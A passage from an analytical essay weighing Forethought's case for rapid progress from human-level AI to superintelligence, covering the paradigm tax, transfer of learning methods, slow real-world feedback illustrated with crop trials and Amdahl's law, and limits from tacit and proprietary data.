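The quality problem arises because companies now improve their data partly by paying human experts. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build example financial models. Once AI is better than the experts, it has to produce better examples than any person could, perhaps by thinking much longer about each one. It may also set itself problems that are hard to solve but easy to check.

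The coverage problem comes from new techniques. A current model can work with the transformer because it was trained on millions of explanations, discussions and programs that use it. When AI invents a replacement, that body of material doesn't exist yet. Adding the paper that announces the invention to the next model's training text helps only a little, because a model that learns inefficiently needs examples of an idea in many contexts. Forethought calls the resulting disadvantage a "paradigm tax". A system could be worse than people at using the techniques it invented, even if it matched them at using the techniques it inherited.

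If models need many examples to learn a new technique, AI can write a large and varied set for each one or improve how models learn, but both take time. SIEVE needed about 8,000 practice questions to teach a model 30 shop discounts, and a new way of building AI is much harder to explain than a discount.

Forethought thinks these delays would slow progress but not prevent it from accelerating. Suppose AI would otherwise take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If every step takes 50% longer, the times become six months and one and a half months, so the second step is still four times as fast as the first.

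This works only if the slowdown is about the same for both steps. In the example, the slowdown in the second step could be nearly four times as large as in the first before progress stopped accelerating. But if the two steps would otherwise have taken four months and three, a slowdown only a third larger in the second would stop the acceleration. The slowdown might well grow as techniques move further from anything people have written about, or it might shrink as AI gets better at learning from fewer examples. Forethought expects it to be fairly minor and would be surprised if it more than doubled the total time, but nobody has measured it.

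### Whether a learning method transfers

For the third step, Forethought distinguishes a trained network from the method used to train it. AlphaZero's method can learn both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess is useless at Go. Transformers were first used to process text but also work for images, sound and robot control. Like Byrnes, Forethought cites the human brain, which can learn string theory even though it evolved without any need for it.

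This distinction is correct and often overlooked. A language model's failure at an unfamiliar job doesn't show that a better learning method would also fail. However, AlphaZero is a poor example of fast learning. Its method transferred from one game to another, but it had to play an enormous number of matches to learn each game. The examples are also all methods that became famous because they worked in many domains. The human brain is better evidence, though people bring earlier experience to every subject they learn.

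Forethought argues that companies could do better than evolution because they can test for transfer. They could develop a learning method on mathematics and coding, then see how well it learns World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software or a government's outdated computer systems. If it failed, they could change it and try again. This seems like a good plan, but most of these tests give results within seconds or hours, so they wouldn't show whether a method can learn from results that arrive months later and have several possible causes.

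There is also little evidence about how fast sample efficiency improves. Forethought says it is unclear how much more sample-efficient language model training has become, and is unsure whether training from scratch will ever match human sample efficiency. It expects some combination of in-context learning, synthetic data and entirely new methods to reach that level instead, because humans show that it is possible and companies would have strong reasons to pursue it.

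### When each result takes six months

Even a perfect learner has to wait for its data. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 years' worth of experience. The recordings would be excellent for learning how people in the job talk to customers or fill in forms. But none would last longer than four months, so they couldn't show anyone making a decision and finding out six months later whether it was right.

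Suppose a grower wants to find which of 1,024 water levels is the lowest that will keep a new crop alive, and each trial takes six months. Each trial shows whether the crop needs more water than the level tested. The grower can find the answer in ten successive trials, or five years, by testing the middle of the remaining range each time.

A grower who already knows enough about similar crops to narrow the range to 32 levels needs only five trials. That halves the number of examples and cuts the total time from five years to two and a half, but each trial still takes six months. Thinking faster makes little difference. Ten trials with a month of analysis after each would take a person 70 months, and a system that thinks 250 times as fast would still need slightly over 60.

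Running trials at the same time helps much more. With 31 plots, the grower can divide the 1,024 levels into 32 groups, find the right group in one season, and find the exact level in the next. This takes one year instead of five, but 62 trials instead of ten. With 1,023 plots, one season is enough. The fastest learner in this example is therefore the least sample-efficient, and a company with enough land and money could master the problem quickly without getting better at learning.

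Running parallel copies of a system is a good response to slow feedback, because a thousand copies could run a thousand trials and share the results much better than human apprentices can. But parallel trials don't help when each trial depends on the last one, or when there is only one thing to experiment on. A company can't try 31 mergers to see which works best, for example. Running more trials also doesn't shorten each one, so a result that takes six months to appear will still take six months.

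The speed-ups in the AI 2027 forecast don't cover this kind of waiting. In a comment quoted in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Lifland said that data collection "should be treated separately" from the activities the speed-ups apply to. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, if a fraction $w$ of a job can't be sped up, the whole job can't go more than $1/w$ times faster. If 1% of the time is spent waiting for results, the limit is 100 times, well below the forecast's 250.

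The critic who applied this law to AI research withdrew the objection after learning that the forecast's definitions require AI to be good at every part of that research. But those definitions don't answer the objection for farming, where each trial still takes as long as the crop takes to grow. A more persuasive reply is that better judgement about which trials to run can reduce the number needed, as knowledge of similar crops did for the grower.

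Simulation can avoid some of the waiting, but someone first needs enough real data to build an accurate simulator, as with Dreamer 4. Old records can also help, because someone has already done the waiting. Farms and hospitals have decades of them, and a very sample-efficient learner might find things in them that people have missed. However, records contain only what people chose to try and chose to write down. If doctors gave a drug mostly to their sickest patients, it can look harmful even when it works.

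### Unwritten and private knowledge

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue more broadly for slow progress in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, partly because developers have to learn from real use. A self-driving car company, for example, puts some cars on the road, fixes what goes wrong and then expands. It can't rush because mistakes can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that much of an organisation's knowledge is tacit, meaning that employees use it without having written it down. Developers may therefore have to learn from real use again in each industry, and sometimes in each organisation. Privacy concerns can stop them from combining what they learn.

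Better sample efficiency addresses part of this problem. An apprentice learns tacit knowledge by watching someone and asking questions, and a sample-efficient AI could do the same. Forethought suggests that AI could learn skills specific to one role by shadowing the person who does the job. But this is slower than learning from a thousand recordings, because there is only one person to watch and some situations come up only once a year. Fast learning also does nothing about the risk of mistakes, so a hospital might still want a long record of safe use before it trusts a system.

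Companies may also refuse to let AI developers watch how they work. Many have exclusive data that gives them an advantage over competitors, and AI developers now attract business customers by promising never to train on their data. This limits Kokotajlo's idea of learning from every deployed copy, since the copies that would learn the most about unfamiliar work are inside these companies.

Forethought replies that a developer could pay more for the data than the company could earn from keeping it, because AI trained on it would be valuable across the economy. But it gives an example in which such deals fail even though everyone could gain. Three sandwich companies earn $1 a year each. If all three sell their data, the industry's profit rises to $9, or $3 each. If only two sell, it rises to $5, but the third company has something scarce and takes $4. The two that sold are left with $1 between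 them, half of what they earned before. So if the other two sell, each company would do better by holding out for $4 than by selling for $3.

A developer could avoid this problem through an exclusive deal, training a version of its AI on one company's data and letting only that company use it. Competitors would then feel pressure to make similar deals, and Forethought guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to automate most work within a year of the explosion in AI research. This seems more plausible for a call centre, where a system can get feedback within minutes on whether it solved the customer's problem, than for an insurer writing policies that may not produce a claim for ten years. Forethought acknowledges that exclusive deals would also slow learning, because each company's AI could learn only from that company's experience.
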